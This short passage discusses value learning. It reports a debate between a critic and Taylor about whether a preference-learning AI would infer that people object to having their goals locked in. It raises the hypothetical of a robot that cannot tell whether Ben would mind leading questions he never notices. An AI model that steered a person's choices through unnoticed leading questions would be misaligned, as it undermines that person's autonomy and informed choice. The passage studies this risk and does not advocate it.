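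The critic thought that the learner wouldn't need a special model of autonomy to avoid locking in people's current goals. People don't usually lock in their own goals, so any set of preferences that correctly explains their behaviour won't favour doing so either. Taylor accepted that a good learner should infer a preference against lock-in from the data, but she wanted an explanation of why that preference would be among the hypotheses it considers. Her concern seems justified for forms of control that people haven't encountered before. Ben's refusal to let anyone else order for him is evidence that he values making his own choices, but the robot may not be able to infer from it whether he would mind leading questions that he never notices.
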